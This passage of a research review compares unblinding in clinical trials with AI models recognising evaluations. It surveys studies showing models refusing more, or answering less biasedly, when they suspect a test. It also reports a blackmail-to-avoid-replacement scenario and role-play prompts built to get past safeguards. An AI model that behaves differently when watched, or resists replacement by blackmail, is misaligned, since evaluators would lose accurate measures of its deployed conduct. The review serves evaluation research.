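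Sham patients who believed in the treatment also reported much less pain, averaging 22.5 points against 42.4 for those who didn't. Belief may have reduced the pain they felt or reported, or having less pain may have led them to believe. Gevers‐Montoro and colleagues say they can't tell from their data which came first. The same uncertainty affects their most striking result, that real manipulation beat the sham by 26.9 points among people who guessed correctly but by only 3 points among people who guessed wrongly. The 14 sham patients who guessed correctly may have done so because they hadn't improved.

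Bang's simulations show why wishful thinking need not bias the comparison between arms. Suppose people who guess "treatment" overstate their improvement by 0.2 standard deviations on average, and people who guess "control" understate theirs by the same amount. If 60% of an arm guess treatment, 20% guess control and 20% are unsure, the arm's average rises by 0.6 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.08. If both arms guess this way, both averages rise by 0.08 and the difference between them doesn't change. But if 60% of the control arm correctly guess control instead and 20% guess treatment, that arm's average falls by 0.08 and the treatment gains a false advantage of 0.16.

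The cancellation is less exact when a treatment works and belief exaggerates large improvements more than small ones. In that case, with a true effect of 0.3, wishful thinking left a bias of 0.02 to 0.07. Bang warns that the name "wishful thinking" may misdescribe the cause, since people may not be wishing for anything and may just assume that whatever looks like treatment is real.

A similar sham produced a different pattern in Switzerland. In *'Which treatment do you believe you received?'*, Muñoz Laguna, Kurmann and colleagues (2025) found Bang values of 0.50 in the real arm and 0.37 in the sham arm after the first visit, so people in both arms tended to guess correctly. Only 29 of the 81 participants had recent back pain, so relief is unlikely to explain most of the correct guesses. About half had previously received manual therapy, compared with 13% in the other trial, and may have known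 what the real treatment feels like.

### Drugs that reveal themselves

Blinding is especially difficult with psychoactive drugs, because people can feel the drug's mental effects whether or not it helps their condition. Wilsey and colleagues gave people with spinal cord injury or disease cannabis vapour of different strengths in separate eight-hour sessions, then asked whether they had received an active drug. Participants guessed correctly 55% of the time for the placebo, 65% for the weaker dose and 93% for the stronger one.

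In another cannabis trial, participants tried four strengths in turn. In the first round, one of the five people on placebo and none of the five on the strongest dose correctly identified what they had received. In later rounds, nine of 16 identified the placebo and ten of 16 identified the strongest dose. The first-round groups were tiny, but trying one strength probably made the next easier to identify.

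Asking early can confirm that participants know their treatment, but it can't restore the blinding. Some trials therefore use an active placebo. One pain trial used the sedative lorazepam because, like morphine, it causes sleepiness and dizziness, but about two thirds of participants identified it as the placebo. Wilsey and colleagues suggest that the dose was too low. Blinding was more successful in a sleep trial that compared nabilone, a synthetic cannabinoid, with the antidepressant amitriptyline. Only 41% of participants identified the nabilone period and 29% the amitriptyline period. But amitriptyline can also improve sleep, so the comparison couldn't show how much better nabilone is than nothing.

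Trials of psychedelics and MDMA have the same problem. In August 2024 the US Food and Drug Administration declined to approve MDMA-assisted therapy for post-traumatic stress disorder, after its reviewers warned that unblinding made the benefit hard to interpret. Sackett's argument only weakly defends these trials, because the drug's mental effects appear within hours and a lasting recovery takes much longer. But if the experience is part of how the treatment works, asking participants why they guessed as they did cannot fully separate the side effect from the benefit.

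### What gives a test away to a model

When a model correctly identifies a test, the cause affects both what the guess means and what the evaluator should do about it.

| Clue | Example | Possible check |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial detail | Every employee in a company directory has a placeholder name | Replace the detail and rerun the task |
| Benchmark format | A question with four lettered options | Rewrite it as an ordinary message |
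| Memorised item | A published problem from the training data | Use a new problem of the same kind |
| The model's own conduct | The model has just refused a request | Ask before it responds |

A model that has memorised a test problem may also have memorised the answer. Its score will then be too high, even if it neither detects that it is being tested nor behaves differently because of it.

Guesses based on the model's own conduct most closely match Sackett's case. Suppose a model refuses 70% of requests in an evaluation and 30% in deployment, only because the evaluation contains more harmful requests. It is then asked where each conversation came from, and it labels every conversation containing a refusal as a test. The simple index is 0.40, as in the insomnia table, even though the model's beliefs about testing had no influence on its refusals.

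A model's own bad behaviour can also lead it to infer that it is being tested, as may have happened when Claude Mythos 5 reasoned that its real targets were simulated. A model may also say that it thinks it is being tested only after it has settled on an answer.

### The pull of benchmark format

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* separated a prompt's format from its purpose. The study used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open-weight model, and four kinds of prompt. The evaluation prompts were structured benchmark questions and opening lines from a benchmark of everyday dialogue. The deployment prompts were real users' opening messages to a chatbot and versions of such messages that another model had rewritten as benchmark questions.

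The standard probe was trained on benchmark questions and ordinary user messages, so a prompt's format always matched its purpose in the training data. A second probe was trained on all four kinds of prompt. The table shows how often each probe labelled a prompt as an evaluation.

| Prompt | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Lines from the dialogue benchmark | 0% | 100% |
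| Users' messages | 0% | 0% |
| Users' messages rewritten as benchmark questions | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had evidently learned to detect layout. It probably wasn't detecting length, because the study matched the lengths of the probe's training prompts. It probably wasn't detecting formal language either, because it still labelled almost none of the users' messages as evaluations when they were made more academic without changing their structure.

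The second probe's success is weaker evidence that it had found awareness of testing. One line of everyday dialogue has little to mark it as a test, so a probe that identifies all such lines has probably learned what that dataset looks like. The check couldn't rule this out because its prompts came from the same four sources as the training prompts. Neither probe labelled any of 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as evaluations, although all of them were test items.

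These results don't show that the model is unaware of tests. Real users seldom send questions with four lettered options, so the format could be as reasonable a clue for a model as a dry mouth is for a patient. An evaluator could check whether the model inferred anything from the format by asking it where the rewritten messages came from, or by steering its activations along the probe's direction.

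### Asking a model before, during and after a run

An evaluator can question the model early without making it suspicious for the rest of the run. The evaluator copies the run at the chosen point, questions only the copy and lets the original continue.

Suppose an agent has to decide partway through a task whether to report its own mistake. The evaluator questions copies of the agent at three points in 100 evaluation runs and 100 deployment runs. The results below are invented.

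| When the copy is asked | "Test" in evaluation | "Test" in deployment | Simple index |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the opening prompt | 30 | 20 | 0.10 |
| Just before the decision | 60 | 25 | 0.35 |
| At the end of the run | 85 | 30 | 0.55 |

The opening prompt contains few signs of a test. The rise to 0.35 must come from something that happened while the agent worked, such as tool output that looked fake, so the evaluator should examine the simulated environment first. The further rise to 0.55 came after the decision and can't have influenced it.

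The bias formula should therefore use the middle figure. If believing it is being tested makes the agent 10 percentage points less likely to hide its mistake, the evaluation understates the rate of hiding by 0.35 × 10 = 3.5 points. Using the final index instead would give 5.5 points. Scores from finished transcripts, such as those in EvalDetectBench, are also measured late, so they could mislead in the same way.

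The late rise could come from the agent's behavior or from clues that appeared after the decision. To tell these apart, the evaluator could edit some copies so that the agent appears to have made the opposite choice, keep everything else the same and ask again. If the answers change, the agent is inferring the setting partly from its own behavior.

The question can still prime the copy, so the early figures may overstate the original's suspicion. Probe readings at the same points would avoid priming but would not solve the problem of format. Long tasks also contain many decisions, and what the agent does at one gives it evidence about the setting before the next, so an evaluator would need a separate measurement before each decision that matters.

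## How much knowing changes the result

A blinding index measures how well participants know which arm they are in, but the bias also depends on how strongly that knowledge affects the outcome. For a model, that effect is the factor a − r in the bias formula given earlier. Researchers estimate it by comparing results with and without the knowledge, keeping other conditions as similar as possible.

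### Blinded and unblinded judgements in the same trial

In some trials, two sets of assessors judge the same patients, but only one set knows which treatment each patient had. Differences between the patients therefore can't explain a difference between the verdicts. The trial methodologist Asbjørn Hróbjartsson and colleagues collected such trials in three reviews, one each for yes-or-no outcomes, rating scales and the time until an event. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials*, a 2016 overview of research on bias, reports that in all three reviews, unblinded assessors exaggerated the benefit of treatment when the outcome was subjective.

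An odds ratio compares the odds of a bad outcome in two arms of a trial, and a value below 1 means the treated group did better. For yes-or-no outcomes, the ratio of unblinded to blinded assessors' odds ratios was 0.64. If blinded assessors found an odds ratio of 0.80, unblinded assessors would on average find 0.80 × 0.64 = 0.51, which would make a modest benefit look large.

Researchers can't use the same method for patients, because a patient can't both know and not know their treatment. Instead, some trials randomly assign people to a blinded or an open version of the trial. *Results from a blind and a non-blind randomised trial run in parallel* (Veerus, Fischer and colleagues, 2012) describes an Estonian trial of hormone therapy after menopause that did this with 4,170 potential participants. The blinded version compared hormones with a placebo, and the open version compared them with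 no treatment. The women learned which version they were in before deciding whether to join. 777 joined the blinded version and 1,001 joined the open one. Some women may accept a known treatment but not the chance of a placebo, so the two groups could have differed despite the random assignment.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues combined 12 trials of this general kind in *Bias due to lack of patient blinding in clinical trials* (2014). Unblinded patients exaggerated the benefit by 0.56 standard deviations, or about 1.1 points on a sleep scale with a standard deviation of 2. Monaghan and colleagues add that the discrepancy was greater for invasive procedures and that unblinded patients in control groups dropped out more often. The average exaggeration was 0.63 standard deviations in the ten trials that tested acupuncture. It was 0.17 in the other two, with a confidence interval that included zero,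 so the overall figure may not apply to pills.

The figure can also include a real difference in how patients feel, on top of biased reporting. Unblinded controls who get no treatment miss the comfort of a convincing sham, so they may feel worse.

### Blinded and unblinded trials of the same treatment

MetaBLIND, the largest study to compare separate trials in this way, found that trials without blinding did not, on average, exaggerate treatment effects. In *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (2020), Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues compared trials that used blinding with those that didn't within each of 142 meta-analyses, then averaged the comparisons. Each meta-analysis pooled trials of one question, and together they covered 1,153 trials.

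| Comparison | Who was unblinded | Outcome | Result (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within trials | Assessors | Yes-or-no judgement | Ratio of odds ratios 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96) |
| Within trials | Assessors | Rating scale | Benefit larger by 0.23 standard deviations (0.06 to 0.40) |
| Within trials | Assessors | Time until an event | Ratio of hazard ratios 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93) |
| Within trials | Patients | Patients' own reports | Benefit larger by 0.56 standard deviations (0.41 to 0.71) |
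| MetaBLIND | Assessors | Subjective judgement | Ratio of odds ratios 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18) |
| MetaBLIND | Patients | Patients' own reports | Ratio of odds ratios 0.91 (0.61 to 1.34) |

In this table, a ratio below 1 means the treatment looked better without blinding. The results for assessors conflict less than they seem to, because the intervals for yes-or-no judgements and for MetaBLIND overlap between 0.86 and 0.96. Both are therefore compatible with unblinded assessors lowering the odds ratio by 4% to 14%.

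The results for patients are harder to reconcile. A common conversion multiplies a difference in standard deviations by 1.81 to get the logarithm of an odds ratio. An exaggeration of 0.56 standard deviations converts to a ratio of about 0.36, which is well outside MetaBLIND's interval. The 0.17 from the two trials that didn't test acupuncture converts to 0.73, which is well inside it. Part of the conflict may therefore come from the treatments and control groups in the acupuncture trials.

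Comparing separate trials also picks up their other differences. If the unblinded trials of a drug were larger and more careful, their results would be less exaggerated for those reasons, which could hide the effect of missing blinding. Poor reporting can also hide it. If the true ratio were 0.64 but half the trials labelled as blinded had failed to blind anyone, the measured ratio would be 0.80, because its logarithm would be half as large.

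Comparisons within trials avoid these problems but may overstate the typical bias, because trialists probably use two sets of assessors when they expect knowledge of the treatment to matter. *The impact of blinding on trial results*, a 2023 review, found that comparisons within and between trials both suggest that unblinded assessors exaggerate treatment effects. For yes-or-no outcomes, it rated the certainty of its evidence as moderate for comparisons within trials and low for comparisons between them.

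Other comparisons between trials have found an effect. *Influence of blinding on treatment effect size estimate in randomized controlled trials* compared 224 dentistry and oral health trials and found that benefits were 0.19 standard deviations larger (0.06 to 0.32) when neither patients nor assessors were blinded. *Influence of lack of blinding on the estimation of medication-related harms* found that drugs looked less harmful in trials with unblinded participants, with a ratio of odds ratios of 0.64 (0.42 to 0.97) after excluding studies with no events. It found no difference when assessors were unblinded (1.00, 0.94 to 1.07).

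### Which arm moves

Most of this research reports how much knowing the treatment assignment changes the difference between arms. An AI evaluator usually has only the test setting, so the change in results within one arm is more relevant.

Feys, Bekkering and colleagues (2014), in *Do randomized clinical trials with inadequate blinding report enhanced placebo effects*, tried to measure the effect of poor blinding in trials of drugs for erectile dysfunction. They expected it to raise scores in the drug arm, where people knew they had the real treatment, and lower them in the placebo arm. Scores in the placebo arm improved by 1.92 points in well-blinded trials and 1.56 in poorly blinded ones. Scores in the drug arm improved by 9.40 points in well-blinded trials and 8.33 in poorly blinded ones.

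Both arms did slightly worse with poor blinding, and the drug's advantage shrank from 7.48 points to 6.77, whereas the usual concern is that poor blinding inflates it. But Feys and colleagues could classify only five of 110 trials as adequately blinded, and the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

These studies compare trials that tried to blind people with trials that didn't, but a blinding index usually measures partial unblinding. If bias grows in proportion to unblinding, a simple index of 0.35 would correspond to 0.35 × 0.56 = 0.20 standard deviations of exaggeration for patients like those in the acupuncture trials. No study cited here tests that assumption.

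### Comparing runs that mention a test with runs that don't

A model's runs can be compared in similar ways. Aranguri and Bloom (2026), in *Verbalized Eval Awareness Inflates Measured Safety*, tested open-weight models on about 19 safety benchmarks. A later study that reused their method, *tracing eval awareness emergence through training of olmo 3*, reports that these models mentioned a possible test in about 3% to 6% of runs and refused harmful requests 3 to 18 percentage points more often in those runs.

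Even if the mentions caused the whole gap, they would change the overall refusal rate by at most about 1.1 points (mentions in 6% of runs × an 18-point gap). The effect on a particular model and benchmark can be much larger. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports results for Qwen3-32B on 52 harmful requests chosen because they often led the model to mention tests. The model refused 46.3% of the time overall, but 36.3% of the time in runs without a mention.

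These gaps may not be causal, because the requests that look most like tests also tend to be the most obviously harmful. Suppose a model gets two requests 100 times each. It refuses a blatant request in 90% of runs and mentions a test in 50%. It refuses a subtle request in 30% of runs and mentions a test in 10%. For each request, refusal is equally likely with or without a mention. But across both requests, the model refuses in 80% of the runs with a mention and 51% of those without. This 29-point gap comes entirely from the difference between the requests.

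The Olmo 3 study dealt with this by comparing runs of the same request. The remaining gap varied a lot during training. It generally grew during the last stage, which was reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, but the measurements were noisy.

*The Prompt Is the Tell, Not the Reasoning Trace* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) compares prompts instead of runs. Six models refused prompts taken from evaluations more often than prompts from deployment, by 7.5 to 13 percentage points, and the difference remained significant for five of them after correcting for multiple tests. The two sets of prompts also differ in content, so this comparison has the same weakness as comparing separate trials.

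### Editing the model's reasoning

Researchers keep the request fixed by editing a model's chain of thought and letting the model continue from there. This is closer to having two assessors judge the same patient, although the edit can change more than the model's belief about whether it is being tested.

Aranguri and Bloom applied the method to Kimi K2.5, a large open-weight model, on FORTRESS, a benchmark of harmful requests. They let the model continue from just before a sentence that mentioned testing and from just after it. Including the sentence made the model refuse more often, so FORTRESS overstates how safely Kimi K2.5 would behave if it didn't suspect a test.

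Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff (2026) tried a similar approach on eight open-weight models, including Kimi K2.5. They used four benchmarks of 500 items each, covering safety, alignment, moral dilemmas and political opinions. They inserted a sentence about being evaluated into reasoning that didn't mention it, either at the very start or about a third of the way through. As a control, they inserted sentences in which the model reflected on its thinking without mentioning evaluation.

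Cohen's omega measures how much the distribution of answers changed, and is 0 when nothing changes. On the usual definition, a shift from an even split to 53% and 47% has an omega of 0.06, which was the largest pooled effect of inserting a sentence a third of the way through. Removing the models' own sentences had effects of up to 0.12. Inserting a sentence at the start had larger effects, and on the political benchmark it increased noncommittal answers by 11.3 points (an omega of 0.27).

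Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found much larger effects in *Evaluation Faking*. They gave 17 models 313 forbidden requests, wrapped in a role-play meant to get around safeguards, and began the models' reasoning with a fixed statement that the model was being evaluated. The share of safe responses rose by 33 percentage points on average. It rose from 9% to 98% for QwQ-32B, and from under 10% to nearly 100% for another model of the same size. The average gain for the other 15 models was about 25 points.

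Fan and colleagues compared the edited runs with unedited ones rather than with runs that began with some other statement, so part of the gain could come from interrupting the role-play with any serious remark. They also found that recognising a test or intending to refuse doesn't guarantee a refusal. When DeepSeek-R1 reasoned towards refusing, it still gave an unsafe response 94.4% of the time.

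### What the model thinks the test measures

In *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal*, Qwen3-32B refused 34.7% of harmful requests when its reasoning mentioned no test, 42.6% when it described the user as testing the model's capabilities and 79.8% when it described the user as testing the model's safety. The requests differed between these groups, so the study also inserted sentences into reasoning that hadn't mentioned a test.

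For each of 52 requests, the study took one such run, cut its reasoning at a random point and added a sentence beginning "Wait, the user might be testing". The model continued 50 times from each version. The table shows five of the sentence's 12 endings.

| The user might be testing... | Refusals |
|---|---|
| my ability to follow complex instructions | 48.8% |
| if I follow their instructions | 53.0% |
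| me | 58.7% |
| my boundaries | 60.4% |
| my ability to refuse | 70.7% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows is 21.9 points, but "my ability to refuse" also puts the idea of refusing into the model's reasoning. Two less suggestive endings, "if I follow their instructions" and "my boundaries", differ by 7.4 points. The ending that said the user was testing whether the model could generate such content went against the pattern. It was meant to evoke a capability test, but it produced more refusals than the plain "me".

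The model had refused in 42.3% of the 52 original runs, so even the capability sentences seem to have raised refusals somewhat. But with so few runs, that baseline is uncertain by about 13 points either way, and the study included no neutral sentence to measure the effect of the interruption alone. The difference between capability and safety sentences is better established, and it means two evaluations with equal recognition rates could overstate safety by different amounts, depending on what the model takes them to be measuring.

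### Telling the model in the prompt

An evaluator can also announce the test before the model starts to reason. Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) did this in *Value Leakage*, a study of whether a model's own values distort its factual answers. They asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes. The prompt added that the user would donate to a good cause if the estimate exceeded a threshold and to a bad cause if it didn't, or the reverse.

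An unbiased model's answers would help the good cause half the time. Betley and colleagues doubled the excess over 50% to get a bias score, so a model whose answers helped the good cause 90% of the time would score 2 × (0.9 − 0.5) = 0.8. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 0.8, and GPT-5.6 scored 0.16.

Putting a note about evaluation before the prompt reduced the bias on average, so a bias test that a model recognises will tend to understate how biased its answers are in deployment. But the note may also have signalled that accuracy would count, and a real user who stressed accuracy might get the same reduction.

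The models seldom had a suspicion of their own to discount. Most recognised the donation as an attempt to manipulate them, but only the open-weight models described the prompt as a test. In the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, such remarks appeared in about 5% of runs. Stated awareness therefore probably did little to reduce the bias scores measured without the note, though awareness that the models didn't state could still have affected those scores.

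The experiments differ in what they changed and in what they measured, as the table shows.

| Study | What changed | Effect of awareness | Direction of bias in a recognised test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aranguri and Bloom | A sentence in Kimi K2.5's reasoning | More refusals of harmful requests | Model looks safer |
| Knecht and colleagues | A sentence a third of the way through, eight models | Omega of at most 0.06 | Little or none |
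| Knecht and colleagues | A sentence at the start, eight models | 11.3 points more noncommittal answers on politics | Model looks more neutral |
| Fan and colleagues | A statement at the start, 17 models | 33 points more safe responses | Model looks safer |
| *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* | A sentence at a random point in Qwen3-32B's reasoning | More refusals, especially for safety tests | Model looks safer, by an amount that depends on the sentence |
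| Betley and colleagues | A note before the prompt, several models | Less biased estimates on average | Model looks less biased |

### Room to improve, and the timing of the edit

A model that already gives safe answers 97% of the time can gain at most 3 percentage points from noticing a test. Knecht and colleagues used ordinary prompts that didn't try to get around safeguards, and the models rarely behaved badly. Fan and colleagues used a role-play that made some models fail more than 90% of the time, and those models gained the most. This difference in room for improvement probably explains much of the disagreement about safety.

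The results for Kimi K2.5, which was in both studies, support this explanation. It showed almost no change on Knecht and colleagues' safety benchmark but a clear change on FORTRESS, whose requests are written to get past safeguards. A difference between models can't explain this contrast, though the benchmarks also differ in other ways.

The effects on political opinions and moral dilemmas are also small, but lack of room doesn't explain them, because no answer there is at the safe end of a scale. Timing seems to matter. On the political benchmark, the same kind of sentence had an omega of 0.27 at the start of the reasoning and 0.01 a third of the way through. Knecht and colleagues suggest that models settle on an answer early and mention the test afterwards, so a late mention is more a by-product of the answer than a cause. Fan and colleagues placed their statement at the start, where it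 would have the most influence.

Timing isn't the whole explanation either. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* inserted its sentences at random positions, and refusal rates still differed by up to 22 points depending on which sentence was used. A model's response may be settled later for a disguised or contradictory harmful request than for a political question, so a sentence that appears later could still affect it.

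### Opposite shifts and unusual models

The average effect of awareness across models can be near zero when it shifts their answers in different directions. On Knecht and colleagues' political benchmark, awareness shifted GPT-OSS-120b towards left-leaning answers by 26.1 points, while the other models that changed became more noncommittal. Averaging across models hid the large change in GPT-OSS-120b, much as a pooled blinding index can hide opposite patterns in two kinds of task.

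But cancelling can't explain the safety results. Qwen3-32B produced most of the effect in those, and each of the other seven models had an omega below 0.08. So the studies that rely on Qwen3-32B may have used an unusually responsive model. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* also tested its inserted sentences on Olmo 3 32B and found the same general pattern, so the difference between capability and safety tests is less likely to be specific to Qwen.

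Awareness can also affect the same model differently from task to task. The UK institute tested Kimi K2.5 in a scenario where it could blackmail someone to avoid being replaced, and found it about as likely to blackmail whether or not it mentioned evaluation. Its higher refusal rate on FORTRESS would therefore be a poor guide to how awareness affects blackmail.

### Stated and latent belief

All the edits to reasoning change what a model has written, which may not reflect its latent awareness of being tested. Deleting a sentence about a test is like erasing a patient's answer from a blinding questionnaire, because the patient still knows the answer. If latent awareness drives the behaviour, it will affect the runs both with and without the sentence, so comparing them will show little difference.

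Cutting a mention of testing from a model's reasoning may not remove the suspicion behind it. When *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* cut Qwen3-32B's reasoning just before such a mention, 66% of the continuations mentioned the same kind of test again, more than half of them in the next sentence. Knecht and colleagues often had to generate up to 20 continuations to get one without a mention. The continuations they kept may therefore be unusual, and the model may have suspected a test in those too.

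In *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Montoya, Haskins and Adams studied models trained to use Python type hints more often in tests. After they removed every detected mention of being tested, the models still used type hints more often in tests, by 7.0 points in a Nemotron model and 65.3 points in a smaller Qwen model. Because the training created this habit, these figures don't show how often ordinary models change their behaviour without mentioning that they are being tested.

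Feng, Minegishi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention*, estimated how much QwQ-32B's written statements about being tested contribute to its refusals. They found the neurons (individual units of the network) whose activity differed most between sentences that mentioned a test and sentences that didn't, then fixed those neurons at their average activity for the sentences without a mention. This nearly eliminated the statements about being tested, and the model refused fewer harmful requests.

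Refusals fell even on questions where the model never mentioned a test, with or without the intervention. Fixing 30,000 of these neurons lowered the refusal rate on those questions from 56.5% to 46.4%, while fixing the same number of randomly chosen neurons lowered it only to 54.5%.

Feng and colleagues then divided the whole fall in refusals among three possible causes.

| Cause of the fall in refusals | Share |
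|---|---|
| Loss of the written statement | 4–10% |
| Direct effect of the neurons on refusal | 48–57% |
| Loss of latent awareness and other internal changes | 39–47% |

To isolate the direct effect, the researchers repeated the intervention but preserved the part of the neurons' output that pushes the model towards refusing. The interval for the written statement includes zero. The last row is an upper limit on the effect of latent awareness, because it also includes the effect of anything else the intervention changed.

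A written statement can be enough to make QwQ-32B refuse, even if it isn't usually why the model refuses. This could explain why Feng and colleagues' result seems to contradict that of Fan and colleagues, who raised the same model's safety rate by 89 points with a written statement. Fan and colleagues added the statement to every run, on requests the model otherwise nearly always answered unsafely. Feng and colleagues removed statements that appeared in only some runs, on requests without the role-play.

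Editing text probably understates the effect of knowing about a test, because latent awareness remains. Changing activations can overstate the effect, because about half of it in QwQ-32B came from neurons that influence refusal directly.

### From the effect of belief to the size of the bias

The same recognition score can accompany a negligible bias or a very large one. In the invented 400-run example, the simple index was 0.54. The table multiplies that index by several of the effects above, treating each as if it were the effect of a model's belief that it is being tested.

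| Effect on safe or refusing responses | Bias with an index of 0.54 |
|---|---|
| 3 points, equivalent to Knecht and colleagues' largest pooled effect for a later insertion, on an even split | 1.6 points |
| 6.5 points, Qwen3-32B with the sentence about complex instructions | 3.5 points |
| 28.4 points, Qwen3-32B with the sentence about refusing | 15 points |
| 33 points, Fan and colleagues' average | 18 points |
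| 89 points, Fan and colleagues' result for QwQ-32B | 48 points |

These are illustrations, since a model made to write a sentence doesn't necessarily believe it. They still show why an evaluator can't reuse a value of a − r measured on another model or benchmark, just as a trialist can't apply the exaggeration found in acupuncture trials to a sleeping pill.

The direction of the effect is more consistent than its size. In most of these experiments, awareness made the model refuse more or answer with less bias, so a recognised test would overstate how well the model behaves in deployment. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* describes steering experiments on Claude Sonnet 4.5 that found an effect in the same direction. But nearly all the evidence on direction concerns requests that a model can refuse. In the OpenAI results described earlier, every model did worse in evaluations than in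 production, which is a reason not to assume that tests overstate how well agents behave on long tasks.

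## Correcting results when blinding has failed

Trialists who find that participants worked out which treatment they received may try to correct the result using the participants' guesses. They might analyse only the people who guessed wrongly, or adjust for the guess, for example by comparing the arms among people who gave the same answer. Either method can add bias, even to a result that had none. Evaluators who discard runs in which a model mentions being tested take the same risk.

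### Why adjusting for the guess can add bias

In the insomnia trial, several causal paths could connect the pill, the guess and the sleep rating:

- The pill improves sleep, which raises the rating.
- The pill dries the mouth, the dry mouth suggests the drug, and that belief raises the rating.
- The pill improves sleep, and the improvement suggests the drug. This is the path behind Sackett's objection.
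- A cheerful temperament makes people more likely to believe they got the drug and also more generous in their ratings.

Random assignment keeps temperament from influencing who gets the pill. Loewinger, Stensrud and colleagues (2026) therefore argue in *Causal Inference in Studies with Functional Unmasking* that unblinding does not confound a randomised trial. The difference between the arms still measures the effect of being assigned to the pill, although part of that effect may have come through people's expectations. To remove that part, a trialist needs to estimate the controlled direct effect, which is the difference the pill would make if everyone's expectations were held at the same level.

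Grouping people by guess doesn't achieve this, because a guess depends on both the pill and the person. Someone in the placebo arm who guesses "drug" did so without a drug-induced dry mouth, so they are probably an optimist. Someone in the drug arm may guess "drug" only because of a dry mouth. So among people with the same guess, the two arms contain different kinds of people. Statisticians call this collider bias, because two causes "collide" at the variable used for grouping.

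Suppose that neither the pill nor belief affects sleep. Each 100-person arm has 50 cheerful people, who rate their sleep 7, and 50 gloomy people, who rate it 5. In the drug arm, all 50 cheerful people and 25 of the gloomy people guess "drug". In the placebo arm, 25 of the cheerful people and none of the gloomy people guess "drug".

| People compared | Drug arm | Placebo arm | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|
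| Everyone | 6.0 | 6.0 | 0 |
| Guessed wrongly | 5.0 | 7.0 | −2.0 |
| Guessed "drug" | 6.3 | 7.0 | −0.7 |
| Guessed "placebo" | 5.0 | 5.7 | −0.7 |

The simple comparison of all participants gives the right answer, but each attempted correction makes an inert pill look harmful. Even if the pill added half a point, people who made the same guess about their treatment would appear to do about 0.2 points worse on it.

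Loewinger and colleagues produced a similar reversal in a simulated trial, where a strongly beneficial treatment appeared harmful at each level of belief. They were responding to analyses like one in Lykos's MDMA application, which US regulators turned down. A statistical consultant to Lykos had shown the regulator's advisers that the effect varied substantially with what patients believed they had taken. Collider bias could produce such variation, as could the placebo effect, so the variation may not measure the placebo effect alone.

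### Resampling to a correct-guess rate of one half

*The difference between ‘placebo group’ and ‘placebo control’* (Szigeti, Nutt and colleagues, 2023) proposes a correction that uses the data from every group to estimate what a trial would have found if only half the guesses had been right.

1. Sort participants into four groups by treatment and guess.
2. Fit a smooth curve to the distribution of scores in each group.
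3. Draw random scores from the curves, half from people who guessed correctly and half from people who guessed wrongly. Within each half, keep the original ratio of drug to placebo.
4. Compare the arms in this artificial trial. Repeat the draw 100 times, then average the estimated effects and their p-values.

Suppose 70 of the 100 people in each arm guess their treatment correctly, the pill adds 1 point to the sleep rating, and believing they took the pill adds 2. The raw difference between the arms is 1 + (0.7 − 0.3) × 2 = 1.8 points. In the artificial trial, half of each arm believe they took the pill, so the effect of belief cancels and the difference is 1 point.

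Szigeti and colleagues tested the method on simulated trials of 230 people, with a correct-guess rate of 70%. They ran 500 trials for each row of the table. The percentages show how often the analysis found a statistically significant effect.

| True drug effect | Expectations favour the drug | Raw estimate | Adjusted estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No | 0.0 (5%) | 0.0 (6%) |
| 3 | No | 3.0 (86%) | 3.0 (84%) |
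| 0 | Yes | 2.9 (78%) | 0.0 (3%) |
| 3 | Yes | 5.7 (99%) | 3.0 (82%) |

In the simulations, the adjustment removed nearly all the false positives and missed only slightly more real effects. But the simulated participants guessed their treatment only from side effects, and nothing else influenced both their guesses and their scores, which may not be true in a real trial.

In the invented insomnia tables from the discussion of Sackett, 70 people slept better in the drug arm and 30 in the placebo arm, and everyone who slept better guessed "drug". After resampling, half of each arm sleeps better, so the estimated effect is zero. That estimate is correct if dry mouth made people believe they were taking the drug and that belief improved their sleep. But if the pill itself improved sleep, the adjustment has erased a real benefit of 40 percentage points.

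Szigeti and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They call unblinding through real improvement "benign" and unblinding through side effects "malicious", and they tell investigators to find out which occurred before using the method. Both may have occurred, since the same person can notice a dry mouth and better sleep.

Shared causes are a separate problem for resampling. In the example with cheerful and gloomy people, resampling gives the inert pill an effect of −0.7, just as grouping by guess does. Loewinger and colleagues make this objection to a related method by Szigeti and Heifets, which resamples a trial to balance expectations between the arms. Balancing the sample doesn't make the people in it comparable. Loewinger and colleagues derive cases where the method's estimate has the opposite sign from the true direct effect.

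A correct-guess rate of one half doesn't guarantee equal beliefs in the two arms either. Suppose 90 of 100 people in the drug arm and 50 of 100 in the placebo arm guess "drug", which gives a simple index of 0.40. The steps above produce an artificial drug arm in which 79% guess "drug" and an artificial placebo arm in which 70% do. The index falls to 0.09, so some of the effect of expectations remains.

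### What the adjustment did to the microdosing results

Szigeti and colleagues applied the method to their own trial of microdosing, which means taking very small amounts of a psychedelic such as LSD. People who already planned to microdose hid their doses in opaque capsules and used empty capsules as placebos. The investigators used QR codes to track which capsules were placebos. The reanalysis covered 233 observations from the first week, when 72% of guesses were right.

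| Outcome | Raw difference (p-value) | Adjusted difference (p-value) |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional state | 3.2 (0.01) | 1.1 (0.43) |
| Energy | 11.5 (<0.001) | 6.8 (0.04) |
| Mood | 6.4 (0.02) | 2.7 (0.42) |
| Creativity | 6.4 (0.01) | 2.0 (0.48) |
| Depression | −1.2 (0.04) | −1.1 (0.10) |

Szigeti and colleagues conclude that all of these differences except energy could be false positives. That conclusion is reasonable for emotional state, mood and creativity, where more than half of the difference disappeared. It is weaker for depression, where the estimate hardly changed and lost significance because a borderline p-value crossed 0.05. Scores on computerised cognitive tests, which depend less on how people feel about the capsule, showed no difference before or after the adjustment.

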